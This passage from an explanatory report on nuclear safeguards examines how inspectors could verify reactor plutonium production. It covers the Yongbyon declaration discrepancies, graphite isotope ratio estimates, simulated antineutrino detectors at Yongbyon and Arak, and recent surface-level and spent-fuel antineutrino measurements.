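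Measured counts are still a few percent below the predictions from electron data, and the spectrum differs from the predictions by about 10% between 5 and 7 MeV. That is as large as many of the changes that burnup causes over a whole cycle. The estimate that a million events would give the plutonium content to within 40 kg assumed that physicists knew the spectrum to 2%, so it was too optimistic for a method that relies on theory alone.

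A relative measurement is much less vulnerable to such errors. If every isotope emitted 6% fewer detectable antineutrinos than predicted, the count would be 6% lower throughout the cycle, and the percentage fall would be the same. But an error that affects only one isotope does not cancel. In the worked example, lowering only the uranium-235 value by 5% would reduce the expected fall from 9.3% to 7.8%. An inspector using the wrong value could mistake that difference for a change in the fuel.

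Large physics experiments have helped identify the isotopes responsible. Daya Bay, a group of detectors near reactors in southern China, tracked how the antineutrino count changed as the fission fractions shifted. Its 2017 results pointed to uranium-235 as the main source of the shortfall. Physicists can now base predictions directly on such measurements and avoid much of the uncertain nuclear data. Zhang and colleagues consider this promising, but caution that the existing measurements cover too few types of reactor and do not resolve the energies finely enough for every use. In 2019 Bernstein and colleagues called it "mandatory, and entirely feasible" to calibrate the flux at a range of reactors and at different stages of the fuel cycle.

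*Fissile isotopes antineutrino spectra* (2022) separates the spectrum that the group measured at Rovno in the late 1980s into contributions from the four isotopes. It also finds more events than expected below about 2.5 to 3 MeV. Part of the excess may come from the detector's limited energy resolution, and part from spent fuel in the pond beside the reactor.

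## Yongbyon and Arak: could a reactor's lost history be recovered?

At Rovno and San Onofre, physicists already knew what the reactors were doing and used them to test their detectors. Inspectors have a harder task when a state has run a reactor for years without inspections, or has shut inspectors out for a few months and then let them back in. They have to work out from physical evidence how much plutonium the reactor made and whether any fuel left the core.

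The best-documented case is North Korea, which started a reactor at Yongbyon, about 100 km north of Pyongyang, in 1986. IAEA inspectors did not see it until 1992. The reactor had been idle for at least 70 days in 1989, long enough for workers to replace some or all of the fuel, but nobody outside North Korea knows whether they did.

North Korea calls the Yongbyon reactor a 5 MW experimental power reactor, after its electrical output. It produces 20 to 25 MW of heat, less than a hundredth as much as Bushehr. About 8,000 rods of natural uranium metal, weighing some 50 tonnes, sit in channels through a stack of graphite, which slows the neutrons. Carbon dioxide carries away the heat. The design follows Britain's Magnox reactors, which made both electricity and weapons plutonium. North Korean officials say they usually discharge the fuel at 600 to 700 MWd/t, according to *North Korea's Plutonium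 Infrastructure*. At that burnup, nearly all the plutonium is plutonium-239.

### Plutonium and waste that did not match

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium. It said the plutonium came from a few damaged rods, which it had reprocessed in a single campaign in the spring of 1990, and that almost all the rest of the first core was still in the reactor. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994) describes how inspectors tested this account. They sampled the declared plutonium and the liquid waste at the "Radiochemical Laboratory", a nearly finished reprocessing plant. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle freshly purified plutonium.

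The wipes, or swipe samples, gave the inspectors a clock. Plutonium always contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the clock starts again each time a plant purifies plutonium. After t years, the ratio is:

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(t ÷ 14.3) − 1

That ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. It doesn't depend on the amount of plutonium, so a trace of dust is enough. If North Korea had run only one campaign, every swipe should have given the same age. The IAEA's results instead pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

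Isotope ratios provided a second test. Reprocessing separates elements but does not change the mix of isotopes within each one. The declared plutonium and the traces left in its waste should therefore have contained the same share of plutonium-240, but they did not. Plutonium found in the glove boxes also had a different share from the declared plutonium. Because plutonium-240 builds up with irradiation, the inspectors could also estimate how long the fuel had been in use, and they calculated a higher burnup than North Korea had declared.

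Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the UN Security Council that the declared plutonium and the declared waste were like two gloves from different pairs. He said there had to be other waste somewhere that matched the plutonium, and other plutonium that matched the waste (IAEA, 1993).

North Korea replied that in 1975 it had separated a little plutonium from fuel irradiated in the IRT, a small research reactor supplied by the Soviet Union, and that waste from that work had mixed with newer waste. It also said that the agency had not properly accounted for differences in irradiation between rods. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies. But mixed waste could not explain the evidence from the glove boxes, because waste does not pass through them.

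None of these measurements could show how much plutonium was missing from the declaration, because a ratio is the same for a gram as for a kilogram. The undeclared plutonium amounted to a few tens of grams at most if it came from the IRT, but it could be several kilograms if it came from the larger reactor. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) says only that additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms", could not be ruled out.

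The waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated, because it is bulky. Blix estimated about 200 cubic metres of waste for each kilogram of plutonium, so the declared 100 grams would have left about 20 cubic metres, and 8 kg about 1,600. American satellite pictures showed two places at Yongbyon where North Korea might have stored it. One was an outdoor site with the same layout as a waste store near Baghdad, which North Korea had since covered with earth and planted with trees. The other was a building 50 metres long near the reprocessing plant. Earlier pictures showed that it had two storeys, and trenches that could have held pipes from the plant. Earth later hid the lower storey, and the IAEA officials who visited in September 1992 saw only a one-storey military building.

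North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at either place. It said both were military sites unrelated to its nuclear work, and objected that the IAEA was relying on another country's intelligence. The IAEA answered that a military label does not exempt a site from inspection, and in February 1993 it demanded a special inspection, which it had never attempted at an undeclared site. In March, North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

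### The core unloaded in 1994

The reactor's fuel offered another way to find out what had happened in 1989. In spring 1994 North Korea shut the reactor down to replace the fuel, and the IAEA asked to set aside a few hundred rods from chosen positions to measure later. Christensen, Huber and Jaffke (2015), in *Antineutrino Reactor Safeguards*, describe a plan to measure the caesium-137 in a sample of about 300 of the 8,000 rods. A Los Alamos expert told them that this could have given the burnup to within 5%, if good calibration data existed.

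The rods' positions mattered because neutrons are more plentiful in the middle of a core than at its edge. Rods loaded on the same day therefore reach different burnups, in a pattern that physicists can calculate. If workers had replaced part of the core in 1989, the newer rods would have had lower burnups than expected for their positions. But if inspectors do not know where a rod was, they cannot tell whether its burnup is low because workers loaded it late or because it was near the edge.

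A complete replacement would have been harder to detect, because all the rods would still have fitted a smooth pattern. The operator could also have run the reactor harder after 1989, so that the second core reached the burnup declared for the first. Inspectors would then have had to estimate the fuel's age as well, for instance by comparing fission products that decay at different rates.

On 12 May North Korea told the IAEA that it had already begun unloading the reactor. It had said the work would take two months, but it used a faster machine that Western intelligence had not known about and worked around the clock. Nearly half the fuel was out by 27 May. North Korea offered to let inspectors take samples from the storage pond, but they declined because nobody could by then tell where in the core each rod had been. On 2 June Blix wrote that the agency's ability to determine whether North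 Korea had diverted plutonium was "seriously eroded". Fischer (1997) writes in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* that the manner of unloading made any historical analysis of the core "virtually impossible".

### Yongbyon since 1994

In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze the reactor and the reprocessing plant in return for two light-water power reactors and fuel oil. Inspectors stayed to watch the stored fuel. The agreement postponed visits to the suspected waste sites until much of the work on the new reactors was complete, which Fischer expected to take at least five to seven years. The deal collapsed before then. In 2003 North Korea declared that it was leaving the treaty, restarted the reactor and reprocessed the fuel it had unloaded in 1994. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

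The reactor ran from 2003 to 2007 (with a short break in 2005), from 2013 to 2015, and from 2016 to 2018, and North Korea reprocessed the fuel each time. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009 and relies mainly on satellite images. From these it concluded that the reactor restarted in July 2021 and stopped for about 60 days in autumn 2024, long enough to refuel, before resuming. It also saw signs of a new reprocessing campaign in 2025. A larger light-water reactor beside it, which North Korea built itself, has been discharging warm water since October 2023. As of 2026, outsiders know roughly when the reactors have run, but not their exact power or how much plutonium they have made.

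*North Korea's Plutonium Infrastructure* lists published estimates of the older reactor's total plutonium output that range from 25 to 77 kg, although they cover different periods. The first core accounts for only part of that uncertainty. If North Korea removed the whole core in 1989, it gained about 8.8 kg of plutonium, according to Christensen and colleagues.

They cite North Korea's 2008 statement that it had 30 kg of plutonium as support for a complete removal. This is weak evidence because, by their own figures, the cores unloaded in 1994 and 2005 together contained about 42 kg, so North Korea could have had 30 kg without using any plutonium from the first core.

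### The graphite isotope ratio method

The fuel has gone, but the graphite around it stays in place throughout the reactor's lifetime. Even very pure graphite contains a few parts per million of other elements, and neutrons gradually change the isotope ratios of these impurities. The graphite isotope ratio method uses these changes to estimate the total plutonium that a reactor has made. Steve Fetter, an American arms control specialist, proposed it in 1993, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States developed it, mainly for Russia's plutonium-producing reactors.

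Boron is the simplest example. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons readily and boron-11 hardly at all, so the ratio between them falls as the reactor runs:

boron-10 ÷ boron-11 = 0.248 × e^(−σF)

Here 0.248 is the ratio in nature, and F is the fluence, the total number of neutrons that have crossed each square centimetre. σ, the effective target area of a boron-10 nucleus, is about 3.8 × 10⁻²¹ cm². The ratio has halved when the fluence reaches 1.8 × 10²⁰ neutrons per cm². Inspectors do not need to know how much boron the graphite contained at the start, because the starting ratio is the natural one.

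At a fluence of 10²¹, only about 2% of the boron-10 is left, so the laboratory prefers titanium for reactors that have run for a long time. Titanium-48 captures neutrons and turns into titanium-49 several hundred times more slowly than boron-10 is used up.

*A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer* (Gesh, 2004) sets out the remaining steps. A machine reaches into the fuel channels and cuts out plugs of graphite about 1 cm wide and 2 cm long. The laboratory cleans the plugs and measures their isotope ratios with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight. A computer model of one fuel channel converts each ratio into grams of plutonium per centimetre of fuel at that spot. A statistical fit then turns these scattered results into a map of the whole core, and adding up the map gives the reactor's lifetime plutonium production. An operator would find it very hard to falsify the result, because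 only neutrons can change the ratios in this way.

The laboratory tried the method from 1995 to 1997 on one of the two reactors at Trawsfynydd, a Magnox power station in Wales that had just closed. The team took 90 samples and relied mostly on titanium. It worked blind, as Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate* records, without knowing how much plutonium the operator had declared. Wood, Reid and colleagues (2002), in *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium*, give the outcome:

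| Trawsfynydd, lifetime plutonium production | |
|---|---|
| Estimate from the graphite | 3.63 tonnes |
| Calculated standard error | 5.2%, or about 190 kg |
| Difference from the operator's figure | within 0.3%, or about 11 kg |

The close agreement was partly luck, unless the team greatly overstated its error. With a standard error of 5.2%, an estimate would fall within 0.3% of the true figure only about one time in twenty. The operator had also supplied the reactor's design, operating conditions and refuelling history, information that a hostile state might withhold. With very little of this information and about 30 samples, Wood and colleagues expect a standard error of about 7%.

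Even 5.2% is a lot of plutonium at a large power station. At Trawsfynydd it comes to 190 kg, or about 24 significant quantities. Yongbyon has made far less plutonium, so 5.2% there would have been under 2 kg in 1994.

The graphite could also have revealed a complete replacement of the core, which measurements of the fuel might have missed. In the histories that Christensen and colleagues use, the fuel unloaded in 1994 had a burnup of 648 MWd/t, and a core removed in 1989 would have had a burnup of 178 MWd/t. If the first core had been secretly replaced, the graphite would have been exposed to neutrons from both cores, about 27% more than the declared history implied, a difference five times the standard error at Trawsfynydd.

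Each new load of fuel makes the test less sensitive. By 2018, later cores had raised the total without a secret core to about 1,750 MWd/t, so a secret core's extra 178 MWd/t would add only 10%, or about two standard errors. The fuel irradiated since 2021 has reduced that percentage further.

The method doesn't transfer easily to other reactor types. Light-water and heavy-water reactors have no graphite stack, so inspectors would need some other part that has stayed near the core for a known time. *Isotope Ratio Method Analysis of the Ford Nuclear Reactor* (Gesh, 2005) describes the laboratory's attempt to do this at a water-cooled research reactor in Michigan, using metal plates beside the core. The average estimate from five samples was 16% higher than the reactor's actual energy output, and the team expected errors of 10 to 20%.

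### Evidence in the reprocessing waste

If North Korea lets inspectors sample its reprocessing waste, they may be able to work out how many reactor cores it came from. Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025) tested this on a computer in *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*. They assumed that the waste from every core up to 2018 had ended up in one tank. The tank would hold waste from five cores if the first core stayed in the reactor until 1994, and from six if North Korea had replaced it in 1989.

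Their program tries a burnup and a cooling time for each batch, calculates the resulting mixture of isotopes, and compares it with the sample. Repeating this many times shows which histories fit best. The comparison uses eight ratios, including some involving isotopes of barium, europium and samarium, and assumes a 5% uncertainty in each ratio.

When the three researchers started from a wide range of possible burnups, the program found the right value for all five cores. When they deliberately gave it a range that was too high, the results clustered at the lower edge, from which an inspector would know that the declaration was wrong. The program could not recover the cooling times, but it correctly distinguished five cores from six, the question left open since 1989.

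The program estimated total plutonium at 79 kg, give or take 2, when the true history had five cores, and 83 kg, give or take 3, when it had six. Because these totals are so close, the number of batches is better evidence of a secret core. These results come entirely from simulated samples, and the team did not test a partial replacement. A real tank might also contain unevenly mixed waste, or waste from the IRT, as North Korea claimed in 1992.

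### A simulated antineutrino detector at Yongbyon

Sampling graphite or waste requires entering buildings that North Korea has kept closed. Christensen and colleagues asked what the IAEA could have learned from antineutrino detectors outside those buildings, using only the access it had in the early 1990s.

Their detector contains 5 tonnes of scintillator and works by inverse beta decay, like the one at San Onofre. They assumed for simplicity that it registers every reaction. A real detector would miss some, so it might need up to 10 tonnes, which would still fit in a standard shipping container. At 20 metres from the core, just outside the reactor building, it would record about 95,000 antineutrinos a year.

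The study compares two histories. In the declared one, the first core stays in place until 1994. In the other, workers replace the whole core during the 1989 shutdown, then run the reactor at about 18 MW instead of the declared 8 MW until the new fuel reaches the declared burnup. By the time inspectors arrive in 1992, the power and burnup are the same in both. A detector installed beside the reactor at that point could have checked the state of the core but not revealed the earlier replacement.

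An antineutrino detector in place since 1986 could have revealed whether the core was secretly replaced. It would have recorded the reactor's power over time, and the total would give the burnup the fuel should have reached. The antineutrinos' energies give a separate estimate of burnup. After a secret replacement, they would indicate a fresher core than the power record implied. The uncertainty in the amount of plutonium removed is 2.1 kg in the study, so the loss of a core containing 8.8 kg would be detectable at about four standard deviations.

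The IAEA had no access to this reactor in 1986, but it had inspected the IRT, 1.2 km away, since 1977. The study therefore places a detector there from 1978. The detector could pick up antineutrinos from the larger reactor during the roughly 100 days a year when the IRT was shut down. From November 1992, the study adds other detectors to look for antineutrinos from long-lived fission products in reprocessing waste.

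| Position of the simulated detector | What it would measure | Uncertainty (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m from the reactor, from 1986 | plutonium removed in 1989 | 2.1 kg |
| 20 m from the reactor, from May 1992 | plutonium in the core unloaded in 1994 | 3.3 kg |
| At the IRT, 1.2 km from the reactor | plutonium in the first core, from the reactor's power | 2.6 kg |
| 25 m from the waste, at the reprocessing plant | plutonium separated from the first core | 1.7 kg |

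In this scenario, the detector at the IRT distinguishes 18 MW from 8 MW by 3.2 standard deviations. On that evidence, the estimated chance that North Korea had enough plutonium for at least one bomb, assumed to need 4 kg, is about 12 in 13. A year of data from the reprocessing plant raises this to "very high confidence" by the end of 1993. With the reactor detector's results in May 1994, the estimated chance that North Korea had enough for two bombs is 56%.

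These confidence levels ignore most of the background, which makes them unrealistic for the two distant measurements. Scaling the paper's count rate to 1.2 km gives about 6 antineutrinos in 200 days at 8 MW and 14 at 18 MW. The authors estimate that cosmic rays would cause about 44 false events a day in each tonne of detector at the surface. A 5-tonne detector would therefore record about 44,000 false events in 200 days, with a random variation of about 210, which would hide the difference of 8 antineutrinos between the two power levels. The waste would produce only about 9 detections a year. The authors acknowledge that the background would be hundreds to thousands of times larger than these signals, and that detectors able to reject it did not exist in the 1990s or when the paper was published.

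Measuring beside the reactor is much more realistic. The paper predicts at least twice as much signal as background there, though its figures suggest about 260 antineutrinos and 220 false events a day. If physicists knew the average background well, a background of that size would increase the random error by about a third. A detector running beside the reactor from 1986 would therefore have been useful, but North Korea would not have allowed one then. It would have been much less useful if it had started in 1992.

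### A simulated detector at Arak

Iran's heavy-water reactor near Arak, also called the IR-40, was a better candidate for antineutrino monitoring. It was designed to produce 40 MW of heat and would have made about 10 kg of plutonium a year from natural uranium. *Antineutrino monitoring for the Iranian heavy water reactor* (Christensen, Huber and colleagues, 2018), a note first circulated in 2014, applied the Yongbyon calculation to the reactor while Iran was still building it.

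In a hypothetical case at Arak, inspectors have full access for nine months. Then the reactor shuts down, inspectors lose access for about a month, and when they return it is running again with its core closed. After 270 days at full power, the old core would have contained 8 kg of plutonium, about 93% plutonium-239. If Iran replaced the core during that month, it would have one significant quantity of weapons-grade plutonium. Seals and cameras could not rule that out if their record had a gap.

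The simulated detector stands against the outside wall, 17.5 metres from the centre of the core. It has the same number of target protons as the one at Yongbyon, which the authors now say would take a real detector of 10 to 15 tonnes. A fresh core contains almost no plutonium, so it emits more antineutrinos above about 4 MeV, and fewer below, than the old core would. The note finds that inspectors could detect replacement of the whole core with 90% confidence in about 7 days. With 90 days of data, they could detect the removal of as little as 1.9 kg of plutonium with the same confidence.

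The one-week result is only suggestive. In the note's example, 90 days of data separate an old core from a young one by about 5.5 standard deviations. Random errors shrink with the square root of the measuring time, so a week of data gives about 1.5, roughly the stated 90% confidence. If inspectors raised an alarm at that level, about one in ten tests of an innocent reactor would give a false alarm. They could use the early result as a reason to demand access and keep measuring.

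The 1.9 kg figure also depends on how inspectors set the alarm. Bernstein and colleagues give an uncertainty of 1.2 kg for a nearly identical case. By the stricter standard used earlier, 2.93 standard deviations, the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect would be about 3.5 kg. This is still less than half a significant quantity, and far smaller than any loss an antineutrino detector can reliably detect at a large power reactor.

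The results rest on several assumptions:

- The detector can reject enough cosmic-ray background to work at the surface, which nobody had demonstrated when the note was written.
- Physicists know precisely which antineutrinos each isotope emits.
- The reactor is running at full power when inspectors return.
- A computer model correctly links the burnup of the fuel to its plutonium content.

Bernstein and colleagues report that the American PROSPECT detector has since recorded antineutrinos at the surface beside a research reactor, with a signal about equal to the background. The signal at Arak would have been stronger, with about 700 antineutrinos a day against roughly 220 false events, so the first assumption now looks reasonable for a running reactor.

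If the reactor stayed shut, the detector would have to rely on antineutrinos from long-lived fission products to show that the old core was still there. According to the note, this would take 30 days or less if measurements began within a month of shutdown. Bernstein and colleagues expect only one or two of these antineutrinos a day, so the note's claim depends much more heavily on rejecting the background.

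The detector could also have checked whether Iran was using natural or enriched uranium. Fuel enriched to about 3% would cut the plutonium output from 10 kg to 3.9 kg a year. The simulated detector could tell the two fuels apart in about 160 days by measuring how fast the mixture of uranium and plutonium fissions changed, since it changes faster in natural uranium. A single measurement would not be enough, because both fuels pass through the same mixtures.

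### Why large power reactors are harder

Yongbyon and Arak are small reactors, and the results for Arak do not carry over to a power station like Bushehr. Christensen and colleagues give a formula, in the Yongbyon paper, for the random error in the amount of plutonium in a core:

error (kg) = 1.9 × γ × L × √P ÷ √(M × t)

L is the distance in metres, P the thermal power in megawatts, M the mass of the detector in tonnes and t the time in days. The factor γ describes how much plutonium it takes to produce a given rate of fissions. It is low in a core with a dense flow of neutrons, where each kilogram of plutonium splits quickly and emits many antineutrinos. For a 5-tonne detector and 90 days of data, the formula gives:

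| Reactor | Power (MW of heat) | γ (10⁻¹⁶ kg s) | Distance (m) | Error (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon | 20 | 2.9 | 20 | 23 |
| Arak | 40 | 0.30 | 17.5 | 3 |
| Large pressurized-water reactor | 3,000 | 0.11 | 25 | 13 |

Low power alone is evidently not enough to make the error small. Yongbyon has the least power but the largest error, because its plutonium is spread through 50 tonnes of fuel in a low neutron flux. The study of Yongbyon therefore needed long measurements and a computer model of the reactor. Such a model also accounts for the improvement at Arak from 3 kg to 1.2 kg.

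Missing plutonium is harder to detect at the large reactor because its power is much greater. A kilogram of plutonium there emits more antineutrinos than at Arak, but they are a tiny part of the total, and the random variation in that total is larger. With an error of 13 kg, a loss would have to reach about 40 kg, or five significant quantities, to be detected reliably.

The real limit is probably higher, because the formula covers only random errors, not errors in the declared power or the predicted spectrum. At Arak, 8 kg was all the plutonium in the core after nine months, whereas the same amount is 2% of the roughly 400 kg in a large reactor's core.

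Christensen and colleagues conclude that antineutrino detectors could meet the IAEA's goal of detecting the diversion of 8 kg of plutonium within 90 days at light-water reactors below 1,000 MW of heat and heavy-water reactors below 100 MW. Bushehr, a light-water reactor, produces three times the limit for its type, and a CANDU-6, which uses heavy water, produces about twenty times its limit. Bernstein and colleagues are more hopeful about large reactors, where they think a detector could measure the plutonium in the core to within 1 to 2%, or 4 to 8 kg. That would be more accurate than any other practical method for a closed core, but if the figure is one standard deviation, a loss would still have to reach 12 to 23 kg to trigger a reliable alarm.

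### What became of Arak

Iran never ran the Arak reactor. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it agreed to redesign the reactor to produce no more than 20 MW of heat and use fuel enriched to 3.67%, so that it would make much less plutonium. Iran also agreed to send all the spent fuel abroad. In January 2016 it removed the calandria, the vessel that would have held the fuel and heavy water, and filled its tubes with concrete. China took the lead in helping with the new design. In 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Iran had bought a spare set of tubes without announcing it, which suggested that it had kept the option of rebuilding the original reactor.

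Work on the redesigned reactor went slowly, and Iran told the IAEA that it planned to start the reactor in 2026. Israel bombed it on 19 June 2025, during the twelve-day war. The IAEA said the reactor contained no nuclear material, so the attack released no radiation. Schiff, writing in 2026, counts the reactor as destroyed.

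## Newer antineutrino detectors and whether inspectors would use them

Physicists could put their detectors underground at Rovno and San Onofre, but many reactors have no suitable room, and a state may not want foreign equipment inside the building. According to *Monitoring Reactor Anti-Neutrinos Using a Plastic Scintillator Detector in a Mobile Laboratory* (Carroll, Coleman and colleagues, 2018), an IAEA report noted "technical limitations" that kept the agency from adopting the method immediately. The report recommended a detector that is cheap, portable, robust and easy to operate, contains no liquid, works above ground and ideally fits in a standard shipping container.

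Physicists have since built detectors that nearly fit this description. These detectors can show from outside the building that a large reactor is running, but they are still much too small to measure the plutonium in its core.

### Cosmic rays at the surface

The main difficulty above ground is fast neutrons from cosmic rays, which a few metres of earth or concrete would largely stop. These neutrons strike protons and cause pairs of flashes much like those from antineutrinos. One 60 kg detector at the surface recorded more than 9,000 such false pairs a day before further analysis, whereas the San Onofre detector, ten times heavier but underground, recorded 105.

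The number of fast neutrons also depends on the weather, because a heavier column of air stops more of them. If the air pressure rises by 1%, the number falls by about 7%. In a small surface detector, that can change the count by more than switching the reactor off would.

To reject fast neutrons, physicists divide the target into segments, either cubes or bars, and record the light from each one separately to locate both flashes. The neutron from an antineutrino reaction usually travels only a few centimetres before capture, while a fast neutron tends to go farther. The positron also leaves a recognisable pattern because it annihilates with an electron, producing two 0.511 MeV gamma rays that travel in opposite directions and deposit small amounts of energy in nearby segments.

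Lithium-6 makes it easier to locate the neutron. Gadolinium, which the older detectors used, emits several gamma rays when it captures a neutron, and these spread the signal over a wide area or escape from a small detector. A lithium-6 nucleus instead splits into two charged fragments that stop almost at once, so the signal stays in one segment.

Physicists can also use the shape of the light pulse. In some scintillators, light from a heavy particle such as a proton fades more slowly than light from an electron or positron. A computer can compare the tail of each pulse with the whole pulse and reject most pairs in which the first flash came from a proton.

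In *A prototype reactor-antineutrino detector based on 6Li-doped pulse-shaping-discriminating plastic scintillator* (2025), Benevides Rodrigues, Bernard and colleagues measured how much these techniques help. Their 60 kg detector, ROADSTR, consists of 36 plastic bars containing lithium-6. It is a prototype for the Mobile Antineutrino Demonstrator, an American project to build a detector that needs only electrical power and a place to put it. The team collected 43 days of background data and simulated the signal ROADSTR would record 25 metres from a 2,900 MW reactor.

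| Pairs that remain after selecting by | Antineutrinos a day (simulated) | False events a day (measured) | False events per antineutrino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and position | 70.4 | 9,324 | 132 |
| and pulse shape | 62.7 | 673 | 11 |
| and energy pattern of the positron's gamma rays | 52.3 | 356 | 7 |
| and direction of those gamma rays | 11.9 | 34.8 | 3 |

The last step gives the cleanest sample but not the quickest answer, because it discards most of the real events too. The team compares the options by calculating an effective count:

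effective count = S² ÷ (S + 2B)

S is the number of antineutrinos a day and B is the number of false events. The background counts twice because physicists measure it with the reactor on and again with it off, and both measurements fluctuate. Distinguishing "on" from "off" by three standard deviations requires an effective count of 9, which takes about 2.5 days in each state with the energy selection, or about 5 days if the analysis also uses direction. Five hours was enough at San Onofre.

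The simulation slightly overestimates the signal for a power station because it assumes a core that burns only uranium-235. With the fission fractions given earlier for a pressurized-water reactor, the signal would be roughly 4 to 12% weaker.

### Detectors beside working reactors

The strongest result from a detector at the surface comes from PROSPECT, at an 85 MW research reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. It used about 4 tonnes of liquid scintillator containing lithium-6, stood about 8 metres from the core, and recorded more than 50,000 antineutrinos in 96 days of reactor operation. Kneale and Li (2024), in *Summary of the 16th Applied Antineutrino Physics Workshop 2023*, report that it counted more antineutrinos than false events, which they call a major accomplishment for the field. But the liquid would be a drawback for inspectors, and the reactor runs on highly enriched uranium, so very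 little plutonium builds up in its core.

MiniCHANDLER is much closer to what the IAEA asked for. Haghighat, Huber and colleagues built it from 80 kg of plastic cubes, with lithium-6 sheets between the layers, and installed it in a 14-foot trailer (*Observation of Reactor Antineutrinos with a Rapidly-Deployable Surface-Level Detector*, 2018). In June 2017 they towed it to the North Anna power station in Virginia, parked it 25 metres from a 2,940 MW reactor, and had it running in less than a day.

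From August to November, the detector collected about 47 days of data with the reactor on and 28 days with it off. The difference between the two showed 2,880 ± 528 antineutrinos, or about 61 a day. False pairs initially outnumbered real ones by more than 400 to 1. Selecting events by the pattern of the positron's gamma rays reduced the ratio to roughly 100 to 1.

The team still detected the reactor at 5.5 standard deviations because it used the energies of the events as well as their number. Reactors produce hardly any detectable antineutrinos above 8 MeV, so the team could use events above that energy to measure the background with the reactor on and off. It used this measurement to scale the reactor-off data, then subtracted the scaled data from the reactor-on data. When the team used the total count alone, it had to correct for air pressure and lost data, and the corrections were about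 as large as the signal.

The team also had to raise the detector's threshold because plant staff parked containers of slightly radioactive equipment beside the trailer before the refuelling.

In Brazil, the Neutrinos-Angra detector stands in a shipping container 25 metres from a 3,800 MW reactor. Kemp, Santos and colleagues (2024) explain in *Results from ON-OFF analysis of the Neutrinos-Angra detector* that it contains about a tonne of water with dissolved gadolinium, chosen partly because water doesn't burn. In water, the positron gives off Cherenkov light, as electrons do in a spent fuel pond. The plant operator allowed a detector only at the surface. Safety rules also forbid the radioactive sources that physicists normally use for calibration, so the team relies on simulations instead.

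The Neutrinos-Angra detector recorded clearly more events with the reactor on than with it off in two separate periods. *From Safeguards Application to Fundamental Physics* (2024) reports that the excess lay between 4.5 and 6.5 MeV, as expected for antineutrinos. This supports using the detector to monitor whether the reactor is on or off. The often quoted figure of 5,000 events a day is a prediction. For a detector of this size at this distance from the reactor, it is close to the total number of antineutrinos that should react in the water, including those the detector would miss.

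| Detector | Target | Distance and reactor power | Antineutrinos a day | False events per antineutrino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSPECT | about 4 tonnes, liquid | 8 m, 85 MW | over 500 | less than 1 |
| MiniCHANDLER | 80 kg, plastic | 25 m, 2,940 MW | about 61 | roughly 100 |
| Neutrinos-Angra | about 1 tonne, water | 25 m, 3,800 MW | about 5,000 reactions predicted | many |
| ROADSTR | 60 kg, plastic | 25 m, 2,900 MW (simulated) | 52 | 7 |

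A detector under the reactor still gives much better data. Kneale and Li report that DANSS, a plastic detector beneath a 3,100 MW reactor at Russia's Kalinin station, records up to 5,000 antineutrinos a day with a background of 2%. It had collected almost 8 million in seven years.

Physicists are also trying to shrink the detector by using a different reaction, in which an antineutrino bounces off a whole nucleus. This happens far more often than inverse beta decay and has no 1.8 MeV threshold, but the recoiling nucleus gives a tiny signal. In 2025 the CONUS+ team reported 395 ± 106 such events from about 3 kg of germanium in 119 days at Switzerland's Leibstadt power station. That 27% error is too large for monitoring.

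### A trial at a reactor that refuels while running

In April 2014 a team from the University of Liverpool took a one-tonne plastic detector, the forerunner of VIDARR, to Wylfa in Wales. Wylfa was a Magnox station like Trawsfynydd, and operators could refuel its reactors while they were running, so they posed some of the same problems for inspectors as a CANDU.

Carroll and colleagues explain that the container stood about 60 metres from the core, outside the inner security barrier, where it caused the station little trouble. But the antineutrino flux at 60 metres is only about a sixth of that at 25 metres. Scaling up the MiniCHANDLER figures gives an estimate of about 270 antineutrinos a day reacting in the detector. If it registered a quarter of them, as MiniCHANDLER did, it would have counted fewer than 70 a day. With the reactor off, it recorded about 172 false events a day, so a restart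 should have been detectable within days.

The trial could test little beyond power measurement, because burnup hardly affects the antineutrino count at a reactor that is refuelled steadily. A detector at a CANDU could likewise confirm the declared power, but inspectors would still need bundle counters to determine how long the fuel stayed in the reactor.

A later simulation used operating data for all 2,592 fuel assemblies in each core of the two gas-cooled reactors at Hartlepool in north-east England. Robert Mills presented it at the workshop that Kneale and Li summarised, and suggested that it could help predict how the antineutrino spectrum varies at CANDUs and other reactors refuelled in small batches. However, nobody has yet used a real detector to show that antineutrinos can reveal that fuel was irradiated only briefly at such a reactor.

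### Spent fuel at Chooz

Spent fuel emits antineutrinos long after the reactor stops, because some fission products take months or years to decay. Abrahão, Almazan and colleagues (2025) reported the first quantitative measurement of this faint signal in *First Measurement of Neutrino Emissions from Spent Nuclear Fuel*, which *Physical Review Letters* published in August 2026.

They used data from Double Chooz, a physics experiment that ran until 2017 near the two 4,250 MW reactors at Chooz in northern France. Its nearer detector stood underground, 400 metres from the cores, and contained about 33 cubic metres of scintillator. At full power it recorded about 900 antineutrinos a day. The operator normally refuelled the reactors at different times, but in 2017 both were off together four times, which gave 17.2 days of usable data.

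The detector recorded 244 events between 1 and 3 MeV, where the team expected nearly all of the signal. Subtracting the background left 106 ± 18 events. The team had predicted 88 ± 7 by simulating the history of every assembly in the cores and the spent fuel pools. The excess is 5.9 standard deviations above zero and agrees with the prediction. The team found no excess above 3 MeV, where spent fuel should contribute almost nothing. The second detector, about a kilometre away, recorded a weaker signal of 27 ± 13 events, against a prediction of 14.

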